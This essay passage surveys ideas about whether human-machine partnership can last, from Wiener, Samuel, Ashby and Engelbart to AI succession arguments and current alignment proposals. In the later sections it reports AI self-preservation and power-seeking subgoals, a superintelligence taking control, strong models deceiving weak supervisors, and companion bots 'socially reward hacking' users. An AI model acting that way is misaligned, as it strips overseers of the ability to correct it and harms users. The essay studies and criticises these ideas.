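In his later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener asked whether any creator, "even a limited one", can play a significant game with his own creature. He had in mind the Devil's contest with God in the Book of Job. If God is strictly omnipotent, the contest is a sham, but if he is only very powerful, he might lose. The inventor of a learning machine is a limited creator, and Samuel had already lost to his own checkers program.

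Samuel continued to insist that people would stay in charge. Burck's (1964) Fortune article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules and machines to design and build more powerful machines, which sounds much like Good. But Samuel held that no machine would do these things until someone had shown it how, and that people would have to understand more to do so. In Burck's paraphrase, man as "the great originator" will "necessarily be on top".

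This does not follow. Samuel understood how a machine could learn checkers, and the machine still became better at the game than he was. People may always be able to say that they started the process, but that does not make them competent to judge its results or able to overrule them.

Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently. He thought building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds that others estimated the parts would cost over $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That total should be about $10.5 billion, based on Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each.

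Engineers have since taken learning systems loosely modelled on nerve cells much further than Samuel expected, without having to copy a brain. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go. Its successor AlphaZero received the rules, learned by playing against itself, and beat AlphaGo. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton said AlphaZero was better because it "did not use human knowledge".

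People gave AlphaZero a way to learn and rules that defined winning, but nobody showed it how to play at that level, because nobody knew how. Samuel's premise therefore holds if "how to proceed" means a learning procedure and an aim. But to conclude that people would remain superior to machines, he needed it to mean that people must understand a skill before a machine can acquire it, and that version is false. Language models are further evidence against it. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls their skill with language a "totally unanticipated" breakthrough, although he is one of their critics.

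Sutton wants to go further. In a July 2026 talk in Shanghai, summarised in a Chinese news report by Hu Hanyan (2026), he proposed that an AI agent should define its subproblems entirely by itself. He said nobody could yet build the whole design. Such an agent would still pursue a reward, so its subproblems would be "subsidiary intentions" of a kind, but its programmers would not know them in advance.

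Samuel never came to agree with Wiener. In draft comments for an editor of Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) accused him of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears largely unjustified. He also observed that computers were taking over many tasks once thought to be human, and that Wiener would have been far more worried had he foreseen this. Samuel objected to blaming the computer "for man's failings", but Wiener, too, had blamed people for the harm, because they choose the wrong purpose or notice their mistake too late.

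### McCulloch's heirs

McCulloch accepted the idea that people are mechanical, which Samuel presented as something no sensible reader would accept. In 1943 he and the logician Walter Pitts had shown that networks of simplified nerve cells could carry out logical operations. He thought of the brain as a machine, though one very different from the computers of his day. In a documentary film partly transcribed in organism.earth's *The Living Machine* (1962), he compares the brain to the mouth of a great river, where the water from all the tributaries mixes. In his account, this mixing helps explain why a person can go on thinking while thousands of brain cells die each day.

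The film-makers also asked McCulloch about machines that might outlive humanity. He expected them to continue in the general direction that people would have taken if they could, and said they "would be standing on our shoulders". The interviewer objected that without people the machines would have no purpose, and McCulloch replied that they would be "purposeful". When the interviewer asked whether the world would be missing something important, McCulloch asked whether the dinosaurs hadn't been important too. He said that humanity won't last forever, judging by what is known of the sun and other stars, and that something else will come, which people might be the ones to make.

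McCulloch's argument is better than it may sound. People who dislike the idea of machine heirs tend to compare it with a future in which humanity goes on forever, and McCulloch denied that this was possible. If people are going to disappear anyway, many would rather leave behind something that continued their science than nothing. He also spoke only of machines that "might survive man", not of machines that should push people aside, and the death of the sun, billions of years away, is no reason for them to do so soon.

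He was right about purpose in one sense. A thermostat goes on regulating a house's temperature after its owners have died, and a cleverer machine could pursue a much grander goal. But the interviewer wanted to know whether anything important would be left, and the machine's purpose could be real without being worth having.

The interviewer then pointed to McCulloch's two grandchildren and said he couldn't see a machine ever feeling towards its creatures as McCulloch felt towards them. "Why not?" McCulloch asked. He was certain that if he could love them, some mechanism could too. If he could describe that love finitely and unambiguously, he thought a machine could have it. He admitted that the necessary logic of relations was still defective.

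If love is something the brain does, there is good reason to think a machine could love. That doesn't mean any particular machine will, because someone would first have to work out the mechanism and choose to build it, or stumble on it some other way. The exchange also concerned a machine's feelings for its own creations, which it might love without caring about humans.

McCulloch assumed that machines would inherit humanity's general direction because people had made them. If he was right, people could regard the end of the partnership as something like a death in old age, with heirs to carry on the work. Wiener warned that making a machine does not guarantee that it will inherit this direction, so the heirs might carry on something that only resembled the work.

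### From Moravec to Sutton

McCulloch's position is an early form of succession, the view that machines may rightly take over from humanity as its heirs. The best-known statement of this view is the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Moravec's "children of our minds" would usurp humanity in a new, "post-biological" phase of life that people should welcome. McCulloch had imagined machines outlasting people, whereas Moravec's machines replace them.

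Moravec also suggested that people might move their own minds into machines, which would give the successors a more direct link to human values. Advocates of succession still disagree about whether the successors should be transformed humans or separate AI systems. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people who want posthumans to replace our species reject succession by separate AI systems, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves.

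Sutton is now the most prominent defender of succession. He received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Samuel's checkers program was a precursor of this method. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton told a conference in Toronto in June 2023 that it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that some might be more like citizens than tools. Sutton was concerned with how the machines are treated, whereas Wiener had set aside the cruelty of slavery to ask whether the master could stay in control.

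A society of human and AI citizens who cooperate despite having different goals could be a lasting partnership. But Sutton also called AI systems possible "successors". Truthdig quotes him as saying that AI might "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says that humanity's understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

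Sutton told Patel that succession to AI or to AI-augmented people is inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will in time gain resources and power.

The last step is the weakest, because the cleverest people do not reliably end up in charge. Wiener's Greek philosopher was still a slave, however much he influenced his master. At the Toronto conference, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas objected that history has almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is some reassurance about deliberate extermination but not about power, since people have wiped out many species just by taking over their habitats.

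Even if succession is inevitable, people need not welcome it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone at a large AI laboratory who sees no alternative to permanent rule by a benevolent AI but calls this "not my preferred outcome". By contrast, Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, a talk given in February, urges people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that people can choose either to regard AI systems as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to be horrified by them.

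Patel replied that kinship with a successor is little reason to welcome it, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Parents can't plan their children's lives, but they do try to give them good values, and Patel thought people should do the same with AI. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said that parents manage to teach honesty without first settling what morality is. Sutton then suggested that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his main argument that succession will happen whatever people want.

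Sutton has sounded milder about the near future. When Sequoia's interviewers asked him in 2026 whether success for his new company, Oak Lab, would make humans irrelevant, he said, "I don't think that's true at all," and that he expected the world to become more interesting for people. He had also discussed investing with them that day, which may have affected his tone, but his answer is consistent with his long-term forecast if succession comes later.

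The main objection to succession is that nothing ensures the successors will preserve what people value. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told Jacobin that views like Sutton's amount to "playing dice with humanity's future". Sutton predicts that intelligent systems will gain power, but his argument gives no reason to expect them to be conscious, kind, or interested in anything people have cared about. Calling them offspring may change how people feel about them, but it does not give them these traits.

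Sutton's research makes the objection harder to answer because he wants AI to learn from its own experience instead of from human knowledge. AlphaZero became stronger at Go by learning without human games. Losing a few centuries of human opening theory did no harm because the rules still defined a win. No such rules define human values, so a successor that learned them would have to get them from people somehow. Taking less from people would weaken the case for seeing it as building on their achievements.

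## Early arguments that the partnership could last: Ashby, Engelbart and Kemeny

If machines can learn human values only from people, then people may have something to offer even a machine that thinks better than they do. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in cybernetics, described such an arrangement in 1956, four years before Licklider's essay. The American engineer Douglas Engelbart and the mathematician John Kemeny later gave different reasons to expect that people would keep a place beside computers. Of the three, only Kemeny predicted a lasting partnership. Ashby and Engelbart wanted to explain how to build something, so readers have to infer from their designs how long people would stay useful.

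### Ashby: people choose what they want

Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) starts from the limits of the human mind. Intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so Ashby saw little hope of finding a genius to solve society's problems. He thought this search was as misguided as it would have been for the Romans to seek more power by breeding stronger slaves. Watt's steam engine supplied far more power, and a modern workman directs a thousand horsepower, about ten thousand times what his muscles supply. On this analogy, a machine that amplified thinking as much would give its user an IQ of a million. That figure is only rhetorical, because IQ compares people with one another and doesn't measure a quantity as horsepower does.

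The term "intelligence amplification" comes from Ashby's paper. It means using a machine to extend what a person can work out, while the person still chooses the goals.

To show that such a machine was possible, Ashby first had to say what intelligence does. He thought producing answers was easy. A child who doodles for long enough will eventually write cos²x + sin²x = 1, which is one of about 2⁷³ possible lines of 13 symbols drawn from a set of 50. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if someone read their turns to left and right as a code, would spell out the equation over a hundred thousand times a second. They would also spell out every false equation of the same length. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the false ones and so becomes "not more but less productive". Ashby concluded that solving a problem is a matter of appropriate selection, or picking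 a right answer from all the possible ones.

He then dealt with the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, which is close to the argument Samuel later used against Wiener. A medieval engineer might have said that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in, yet a stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because his small effort releases much more energy from the coal. Similarly, a designer can make a small selection that sets off a much larger one, as when a gardener chooses a sieve and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil.

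Ashby measured selection in bits. Picking one of *n* options takes log₂ *n* bits, which is roughly the number of times someone would have to halve the set to get down to a single option. In his example, he wants to telephone a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green. He decides on Green, and his secretary looks up the number in a directory with 50,000 entries:

- Ashby's selection: log₂ 2 = 1 bit
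- The secretary's selection: log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits

Both have selected Green, but the secretary chose from a far larger set. Ashby counts this as amplification because a 1-bit choice determined the secretary's 15.6-bit one.

The extra selection comes from the directory, which somebody else compiled. Ashby gave a similar account of machines that learn. According to the editor's introduction to the paper in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he thought the true designer of such a machine was the combination of its builder and the environment that sends it information. This answers Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, because the environment may have put some of it in.

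Ashby wanted to use amplification on harder problems than finding a plumber. In his main example, people name the conditions they want society to meet:

- fewer than 100,000 people unemployed
- fewer than 10 crimes of violence a week
- a minimum family income of more than £500 a year

The machine then looks for a way of organising society that stays stable under those conditions. It may find one that none of its designers could have found, but they still decided what would count as an answer. Krippendorff's short dictionary definition, *Intelligence Amplification*, says that the machine selects by "an externally specified criterion". On this account machines can surpass people without making them redundant, because people choose the ends and machines search for the means.

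### How far a small choice can steer

Ashby proposed to couple the machine to the economy. The machine would keep sending in random changes, upsetting every arrangement that failed, and could come to rest only when the conditions held. He had already built a small device, the homeostat, that worked this way. It had four needles and four boxes of components that acted on one another. It tried settings from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations until all four needles stayed in the middle. Ashby had not foreseen in detail which combinations would succeed.

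An economy has far more possible settings than a homeostat. Ashby imagined a problem with 1,000 components and 100 possibilities for each. Testing every combination at one per second would take a number of years with nearly 2,000 digits, and a device a trillion times faster would remove only 12 of those digits. If the machine could settle each component separately, it would need only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at the same rate. Ashby thought that social and economic problems often break up into fairly separate parts, but he admitted that nobody had explored this adequately, and he claimed only that the method might work.

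The people who name the conditions may not really control the result. In Ashby's large problem, it takes about 6,644 bits to specify one arrangement completely (1,000 × log₂ 100). If one arrangement in a million meets the three conditions, naming those conditions settles about 20 bits and leaves more than 6,600 to the machine.

Many of those remaining bits may concern details that nobody cares about. But a police state could also meet Ashby's three conditions of full employment, little violent crime and adequate incomes. The telephone example makes steering look easier than it is, because naming Green leaves open only which digits to dial. A small choice of ends can guide an enormous search safely only if people could live with anything the choice leaves open. Wiener's worry about badly stated purposes therefore applies here.

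The people who set the conditions would also live in the society that the machine was rearranging. Ashby says that each of the two coupled systems has a power of veto over the other's resting states, so the machine could not settle on an arrangement that the public kept overturning. This gives the public some protection, but the machine would keep disturbing society until people stopped objecting, and they might stop because they were content or because they were no longer able to object. To save time, Ashby recommended searching in a model where possible, as astronomers had done when they found Neptune with pencil and paper in a few months, when a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Using a model would also let people inspect an arrangement before they had to live under it.

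Ashby's design doesn't by itself require a continuing partnership. Once the designer has chosen the ends and has built and connected the machine, the process runs "so far as he is concerned, automatically".

Ashby's own example shows why somebody should come back to reset the machine. An income of £500 a year was meaningful in 1956. After decades of inflation, a family could have several times as much and still be destitute, yet the machine would register the condition as met. Goals go out of date, and people also change their minds about them. This is a better reason for a lasting human role than any Ashby gave, but it holds only if people can still reset the machine. Otherwise, a machine built to hold society to the old conditions would counteract their attempts to change it.

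### Engelbart: people improve too

Ashby took the limits of the human mind as given and put the extra power in the machine. Engelbart (1962) wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect* for the Air Force at the Stanford Research Institute. He argued that a person's effectiveness was unlikely to be "intelligence limited", because it depended on many things that people could redesign.

His unit of study was a person together with four kinds of help:

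- **Language**: the concepts into which the person divides the world, and the symbols for them.
- **Artifacts**: physical objects, including the ones used for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers.
- **Methodology**: the procedures and strategies with which the person organises work on a problem.
- **Training**: the practice that a person needs before the rest is any use.

Engelbart called the whole the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. It need not include a computer. The Doug Engelbart Institute gives the example of the people of the Kalahari Desert, whose system suits their surroundings very well and differs greatly from that of ancient Egypt.

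Engelbart tested the importance of artifacts by tying a pencil to a brick and writing with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and it had to be larger when he hurried. He argued that a civilisation with only brick pencils would have kept fewer records, done fewer calculations and ended up with different ideas. The experiment didn't test the effect on a civilisation's ideas, which is a reasonable guess for which Engelbart claimed only intuitive support.

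Engelbart described an architect designing a building on a screen with a computer he calls a clerk. The architect tries out shapes, and the clerk works out their consequences, such as a window reflecting the sun strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. This division of labour resembles Licklider's, but Engelbart also expected the architect to change. Most people, he wrote, imagine a computer helping them to do what they already do, which he called a "one-pass" improvement. He expected the gains to feed back, because better tools for handling symbols would let a person form better concepts, better concepts would let them organise more complicated procedures, and those procedures would make still better use of the tools.

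Engelbart planned to start this process among his own colleagues. He wanted four to six people to develop aids for computer programming and then use them to develop more. If there were no obvious gains after a year or so, he thought it would be time to bring in more science. The plan resembles Good's machines that design better machines, except that each round of improvement depends on a person. As with Good's machines, the gains might shrink with each round.

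Engelbart first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplification" because he was not trying to make people more intelligent. He later accepted it, deciding that the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system. The person's native abilities do not change, and he wrote that the system's ultimate capability depends on both the human and the artifacts. Better organisation can get much more out of a brain, but Engelbart gave no reason to think that it could do so without limit. Computers are not tied to fixed native abilities in this way, because engineers can replace them with better ones.

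Engelbart's picture of the future includes a moment when control passes to the computer. A trained user named Joe asks the computer to help him define a new concept. It asks him a series of questions, some of which he answers by marking a point on a line between two adjectives. After little more than a minute, it produces a name and a definition. Joe remarks that the computer is "in the executive seat". He can still take the definition apart and check it, though he says the process now produces definitions that are hard to improve.

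Joe's contribution here does not depend on being cleverer than the computer. The computer needs information about what the concept means to him, and he is the best source for that. Engelbart lists goal setter and policy maker among the human's roles, along with clerk, janitor and "at least a major stockholder". But Joe's computer is much less intelligent than any human assistant his group would hire. The scene shows a machine leading a person through one procedure, and it is no guide to what would happen if the machine were better at all of them.

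Engelbart does not discuss machines outgrowing their human partners in his framework, research plan or conclusions. He credits Licklider with the clearest general case for using the modern computer in this way, and with the phrase "man-computer symbiosis", but does not mention Licklider's warning that the symbiosis might not last. He says that researchers need not wait for computers to become "more intelligent or bigger or faster", and that later improvements in machines will become part of the system as they arrive. This fits his aim of persuading people to begin at once, but there is no evidence here that he had considered Licklider's warning and rejected it.

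His argument has not been tested much in the market. Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay, who said that Engelbart was trying to make a violin and that "most people don't want to learn the violin". Engelbart dismissed ease of use, which matters a great deal in a mass market. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* likewise says that research and market forces took a very different course from his and fell far short of it, though the institute exists to promote his ideas. If Kay is right, people will usually prefer a machine that saves them effort to one that rewards years of practice, and their tools will then improve much faster than they do.

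### Kemeny: machines need looking after

Kemeny's reason for expecting a lasting partnership does not require people to be good at thinking. A pioneer of time-sharing at Dartmouth, he suggested in his book *Man and the Computer* (1972) that the computer might count as a new species. A review in Creative Computing's *Man and the Computer* (1976) lists metabolism, locomotion, reproduction, individuality, intelligence and naturalness as the characteristics he looked for. The reviewer notes that this conflicts with the accepted definition of a living species.

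In the lasting union that Jastrow dismissed, the exchange between people and computers matters more than the biology. As Jastrow's essay in Time summarises it, people would maintain computers, a form of life "dedicated to pure thought", and computers would in return look after people's social and economic needs in a world too complicated for people to manage alone. This arrangement resembles the fig tree and its insect more closely than Licklider's proposed partnership does.

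Kemeny asked whether the computer was a symbiote or a parasite. According to Creative Computing, he answered that people would need "enough understanding and enough foresight" to make sure that the relationship between the two species benefited mankind. He wanted a federally subsidised private agency to develop computer systems for the public.

He was also describing fairly modest machines. Turner (1973), in *Man and the Computer*, another review of the book, found the story convincing because it made "no radical assumptions about computers". Kemeny expected that by 1990 every home could have a terminal for the price of a black-and-white television, with nine large computers serving the whole country. He called the effort of simulating human intelligence discouragingly great, though he thought artificial intelligence was worth some investment for the future. He argued that it makes no sense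 to spend several days teaching a computer something a person could do in an hour, unless the task comes up often.

That remark gives a second reason for people to keep some of the work. Turing had argued that work passes to machines once it becomes routine. By Kemeny's reasoning, people may keep a task that arises only once, even if a computer could learn it, because teaching the computer takes more effort than doing the task. This reason weakens as teaching becomes easier, and anyone can now give a language model a new task by describing it in a sentence or two.

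Kemeny's main argument depends on machines being unable to maintain themselves, which was plainly true in 1972. While that holds, a computer that destroyed humanity would soon stop working, however intelligent it was. But this protects humanity better than it protects any particular person, because a power station needs a limited number of engineers and Kemeny's theory gives the computers no reason to value anyone else. Mutual dependence also doesn't give the two sides equal bargaining power. People could threaten to cut off the electricity, but if they relied on computers for food and water, as in Alfvén's novel, they might starve before the threat worked.

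### What would defeat each argument

Machines that maintained themselves, like those Alfvén imagined, would defeat Kemeny's argument even if people remained the better thinkers.

Engelbart's argument would fail if a trained person with the best available tools did no better than the tools alone. This would be hard to detect because the computer is one of the artifacts in Engelbart's system, so every improvement in the computer improves the system, provided that the person knows when not to interfere. An augmented scientist might therefore produce better work every year while contributing less and less of it. The argument could also fail if people were able to keep growing but found the practice too much trouble.

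For Ashby, better searching doesn't threaten the partnership, because a machine can be excellent at finding arrangements without determining which conditions society should meet. His argument would fail if machines began to set those conditions themselves, or if people kept the right to set them but could no longer tell what they were asking for. A gentler possibility is that a machine might learn to predict what people would approve of more accurately than they could say it. The ends would still be human, but people would no longer choose them, because the machine would use people only as a source of information about their wishes.

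## Relational alignment proposals and what they assume about the future of the partnership

A machine that predicted people's wishes perfectly would serve them reliably only if it didn't change those wishes. Supporters of relational alignment doubt that AI leaves people's wishes unchanged. People's goals shift as they use AI, partly because they use it, so no one can align AI with people once and for all.

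Any kind of alignment is relational in a weak sense, because one thing has to fit another. In relational alignment, what the machine is aligned with also keeps changing, and both sides have to work at the fit for as long as they deal with each other.

The most developed form of relational alignment is bidirectional alignment, which *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) divides into two processes. In "aligning AI to humans", developers and users build human values into AI systems, steer them and customise them. In "aligning humans to AI", people learn to understand, criticise and work with AI, and change their own habits as it advances.

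### Why one-way alignment seems inadequate

Shen and colleagues reviewed 411 papers from January 2019 to January 2024. They criticize alignment research for often treating the task as a static, one-way process of getting people's values into the machine. They cite two studies whose results would have been missed by testing the AI alone. In one, AI assistance changed how writers saw their work, how they did it and how well they did it, which created new requirements for the next writing assistants. In the other, explanations that developers and researchers thought effective did not help people find an AI's errors in practice.

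Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, see a problem in the usual approach to alignment, in which developers specify or demonstrate the goals an AI should learn and people then judge whether it meets them. Both steps assume that the person's goals and judgements are independent of the AI. But someone who has grown fond of an AI may want different things because of it, and may also judge it more kindly. The system then influences the goals and judgements meant to correct it.

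Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, object for a different reason. They expect AI to far surpass people in virtually every field, and they doubt that people could supervise such a superintelligence directly. Researchers have tried having a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. In one experiment, a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised the much more capable GPT-4, which still showed much of its ability. Zeng and colleagues reply that a strong model may deceive a weak supervisor, and that a real superintelligence might have no motive to keep learning from one.

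These objections don't all call for the same remedy. If human values change, developers can keep updating the AI, but that is only repeated one-way alignment. Two-way alignment adds the claim that people should adapt too, which could mean learning to catch an AI's mistakes or learning to be content with whatever it does. Ashby's machine, which would go on disturbing society until people stopped objecting, would produce the second, worse kind of mutual adaptation. Shen and colleagues guard against this by including criticism in what people must learn, so on their account a person who has adapted well should be harder to fool.

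### Proposals for AI as people use it now

In Shen and colleagues' framework, people supply the values, whether deliberately, through ratings or conversation, or unintentionally, through the options they discard. They also check the resulting systems. The AI may be an assistant, a partner, or a tutor that knows more than the person it teaches.

Most of the work on human-AI collaboration that Shen and colleagues reviewed assumes an assistant less capable than its user. They remark that this "might change over time", and they list collaboration with AI of similar or superior ability as under-explored. They want research on how people could check work they couldn't do themselves, learn from an AI that surpasses them, and avoid losing their sense of purpose. They also ask for reliable ways to halt or redirect an AI, practice exercises for its supervisors, and automatic monitors that flag odd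 behaviour.

This is a sensible list of research questions, and it shows that they saw the problem. The answers would help people stay competent partners, but they wouldn't explain why a superior AI would have any use for a human partner. In a later workshop proposal, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025) look forward to "reciprocal human-AI futures" in which people critically engage with AI and evolve alongside it. That would be harder if AI developed much faster than people.

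Kirk and colleagues focus on a single person's dealings with an AI over months or years. They define socioaffective alignment as fitting AI to human goals while allowing for how the AI and the user's social and psychological life influence each other. In their view, the relationship exists mainly because the user perceives it, and whether the AI feels anything is largely irrelevant. Three features make people see a relationship in a series of conversations: each side's behaviour affects the other, neither side is easy to replace, and earlier interactions influence later ones. Conversations with an AI that remembers its user and acts on the user's behalf are likely to seem to have all three.

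The danger they describe is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses friendliness, flattery or neediness to get longer conversations or better ratings at the cost of the user's long-term well-being. It is a social form of reward hacking, as when a cleaning robot learns to knock over vases so that it can earn more reward for cleaning up. This can happen without anyone intending it. Chatbots from the companion company Replika have discouraged users from deleting the app, but even without such pleas, a relationship can make an AI harder to switch off if the user would grieve to lose it.

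Kirk and colleagues judge such relationships by three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (the sense of belonging with others). An assistant that does every task immediately may please its users but leave them less able to do those tasks themselves. Kirk and colleagues suggest designers might sometimes add friction so that people keep their skills.

These relational alignment proposals do not discuss what happens to the relationship when AI outgrows people. Their account of it could still hold, because the person takes part in order to live well, not to improve the AI's work. But a more capable AI would probably also be better at shaping what its user wants, which would make the relationship more dangerous.

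Two proposals also locate alignment in the interaction. *Alignment-Process-Outcome* (2026) replaces one question, whether an AI is aligned, with three about collaborators: whether they understand each other's intentions (contextual alignment), agree on what counts as progress (radial alignment), and choose compatible routes (angular alignment). If someone asks an AI to help shorten a report, for example, the possible routes include cutting examples and cutting whole chapters. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which deals with moral standing, argues that checking an AI's individual outputs misses what builds up over a long relationship. It proposes obligations that grow with the relationship's depth, whether or not anyone can verify that the AI has an inner life.

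Neither idea depends on who is cleverer. People could share an aim with a much more capable collaborator, or have obligations to it. But agreeing on what counts as progress gets harder when one side can no longer follow the other's reasons. And even if people have obligations to an AI, the AI may not respect any obligations to them.

Two more proposals from 2026 apply mutual adaptation to whole populations and institutions, but they disagree about control. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (2026) argues that strict steering and containment limit how far AI can adapt, and so how far people can adapt in response. It recommends that people "steer not the agent but the conditions of mutation", watch what emerges, and be ready to adapt again. Wiener's objection about speed applies here, because readiness to adapt is little help to people who notice a change too late. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*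 (2026) also expects AI and institutions to change together, but retains monitoring, access restrictions and intervention for immediate hazards. It aims for a lasting arrangement in which people keep meaningful agency, and asks for evidence that they would keep it during disruption as well as under present conditions. Such evidence is a much better test of a lasting partnership than how well people and AI get along today.

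### Proposals that need two capable partners

Some proposals work only if the person has something to offer that the AI lacks. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a loop of mutual teaching. The person teaches the AI about their goals and revises the lessons as they go, and the AI's explanations change how the person decides. One such tool is used for joint tasks, such as building something in Minecraft. After each task, it helps the person and the AI agents develop a shared understanding of what they are doing. The loop can continue with a very capable AI as long as the AI still has something to learn about the person's goals, but if it doesn't, only the person is learning.

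*Co-Alignment* (2025) turns mutual adaptation into a training method. One neural network plays the AI and another plays the human. Each chooses its actions based on its observations, its memory and the messages it receives, and a further component learns a set of signals for them to use. The adaptation is meant to be symmetric, which is easy to arrange when both partners are networks, because the simulated human can keep adjusting for as long as the training runs. A real person learns more slowly, gets tired, and may have good reasons not to adjust. The method shows how two adaptive systems might develop a common code, but not whether people could keep adapting as the simulated human does.

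Kapusta (2025), in *SynLang and Symbiotic Epistemology*, states the assumption of complementarity most openly. He proposes a formal language, SynLang, in which an AI sets out its reasoning and its confidence so that a person can question them. He sums up the benefit of partnership in a formula:

φ(Cap_H ∪ Cap_A) > max(Cap_H, Cap_A)

Cap_H is the set of things the human can do and Cap_A the set of things the AI can do. The formula means that the two can achieve more together than the better partner can alone.

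Whether this is true depends on how much the two sets overlap. Suppose the AI can draft, calculate and search, and the human can search and judge. Together they have four abilities, one more than the AI. If the AI also learns to judge, it has all four, and adding the human's abilities to its own adds nothing. The formula then fails, however clearly the AI explains itself. (It also ignores time, which even Good's single machine might run short of.)

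Kapusta also divides authority on a scale from 0, where the AI decides, to 1, where the human does. His illustrative values, which he chose arbitrarily, are about 0.9 for ethical decisions, 0.6 for medical diagnosis, 0.3 for financial analysis and 0.1 for data processing. Expertise is one of the factors that set the value, so authority should pass to the AI as its expertise grows. Kapusta makes an exception for ethics and long-term human welfare, where he says people must keep ultimate authority. This exception is a principle about who ought to decide, so it would hold even if the AI gave better ethical advice, but in that case it would need a defence other than complementarity.

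### Proposals for AI that surpasses people

Zeng and colleagues plan for superintelligence from the start. Their "super co-alignment" combines two safeguards. The external one is a set of automated tests that look for, explain and correct mismatches between human and AI values, with people making the final decision. The internal one is a capacity for empathy. Zeng and colleagues want an AI to develop a sense of itself, learn that its actions can harm others, infer what others think and feel, and come to treat their interests as its own. They draw on the theory that human morality grew out of the care that mammals give their young.

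Zeng and colleagues would start teaching AI empathy while it is still controllable, "like teaching a child". Turing also imagined a schoolmaster teaching a simple machine, but the schoolmaster did not set out to make it kind. Zeng and colleagues hope that an AI that learns empathy early will keep it after surpassing its teachers.

One group of researchers wants people and AI to design shared values together once AI reaches at least the human level. They do not expect a superintelligence to keep conventional human values, and they think people will have to change theirs. In their first draft of the shared values, people respect AI's privacy, AI is altruistic and keeps people safe, and each side trusts the other. They admit that there is "no guarantee" of harmony and that failure on either side would ruin the arrangement.

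Supervision and empathy do compensate for each other's weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues want both because, as they acknowledge, an AI that is good at inferring what people think can use that skill to deceive them. But supervision weakens as the gap in intelligence widens, which was their own reason for rejecting one-way alignment. Safety then depends mostly on empathy, and the early experiments they cite involve agents that put others first in simple dilemmas, which are far from the conditions of superintelligence.

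It is also unclear how people can make the ultimate decision about values they are supposed to design jointly with AI. If people can overrule the AI, it only advises, and if they cannot, the ultimate decision is no longer theirs. Zeng and colleagues may intend human control to come first and joint design later, since they think AI below the human level cannot take part. But by then people would be negotiating with something that reasons far better than they do.

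Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, leaves humans a smaller role. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying of AIs, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." According to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he expects any smart AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so he thinks trying to dominate it is unlikely to work. In his best-known proposal, made at a conference in August 2025, he suggests building AI to care for people as a mother cares for a child. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

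A baby controls its mother in the sense that she gets up when it cries, but it doesn't set her goals or check her work. She decides what is good for it, often over its objections. Under this arrangement, Licklider's human partner would lose nearly every item on the list of contributions and keep only the ability to make somebody care. Mothers also usually want their children to grow up, whereas the people in Hinton's proposal would apparently remain babies permanently.

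Hinton argues that the arrangement might last because most AI mothers would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct, since they wouldn't want people to die. A parent who could take a pill to stop loving a child would refuse it for the child's sake. This is a good reason to expect that an AI that already cares about people would not deliberately stop. It doesn't rule out accidental changes to the instinct, or a rival developer leaving it out. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton did not know how to create such an instinct technically.

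He has since become more doubtful, or at least more open about his doubts. In September 2026 he said that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal someone gives them (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Even a very benevolent superintelligence, he said, would often take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". At a festival in Tenerife the following month, he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems that can change their own code (EconoTimes, 2026, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*). ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts the AI mother with a tiger cub that grows up and eats its owners. People hoping for an AI mother would be in the position of the cub's owners, because they would be raising a system that could overpower them.

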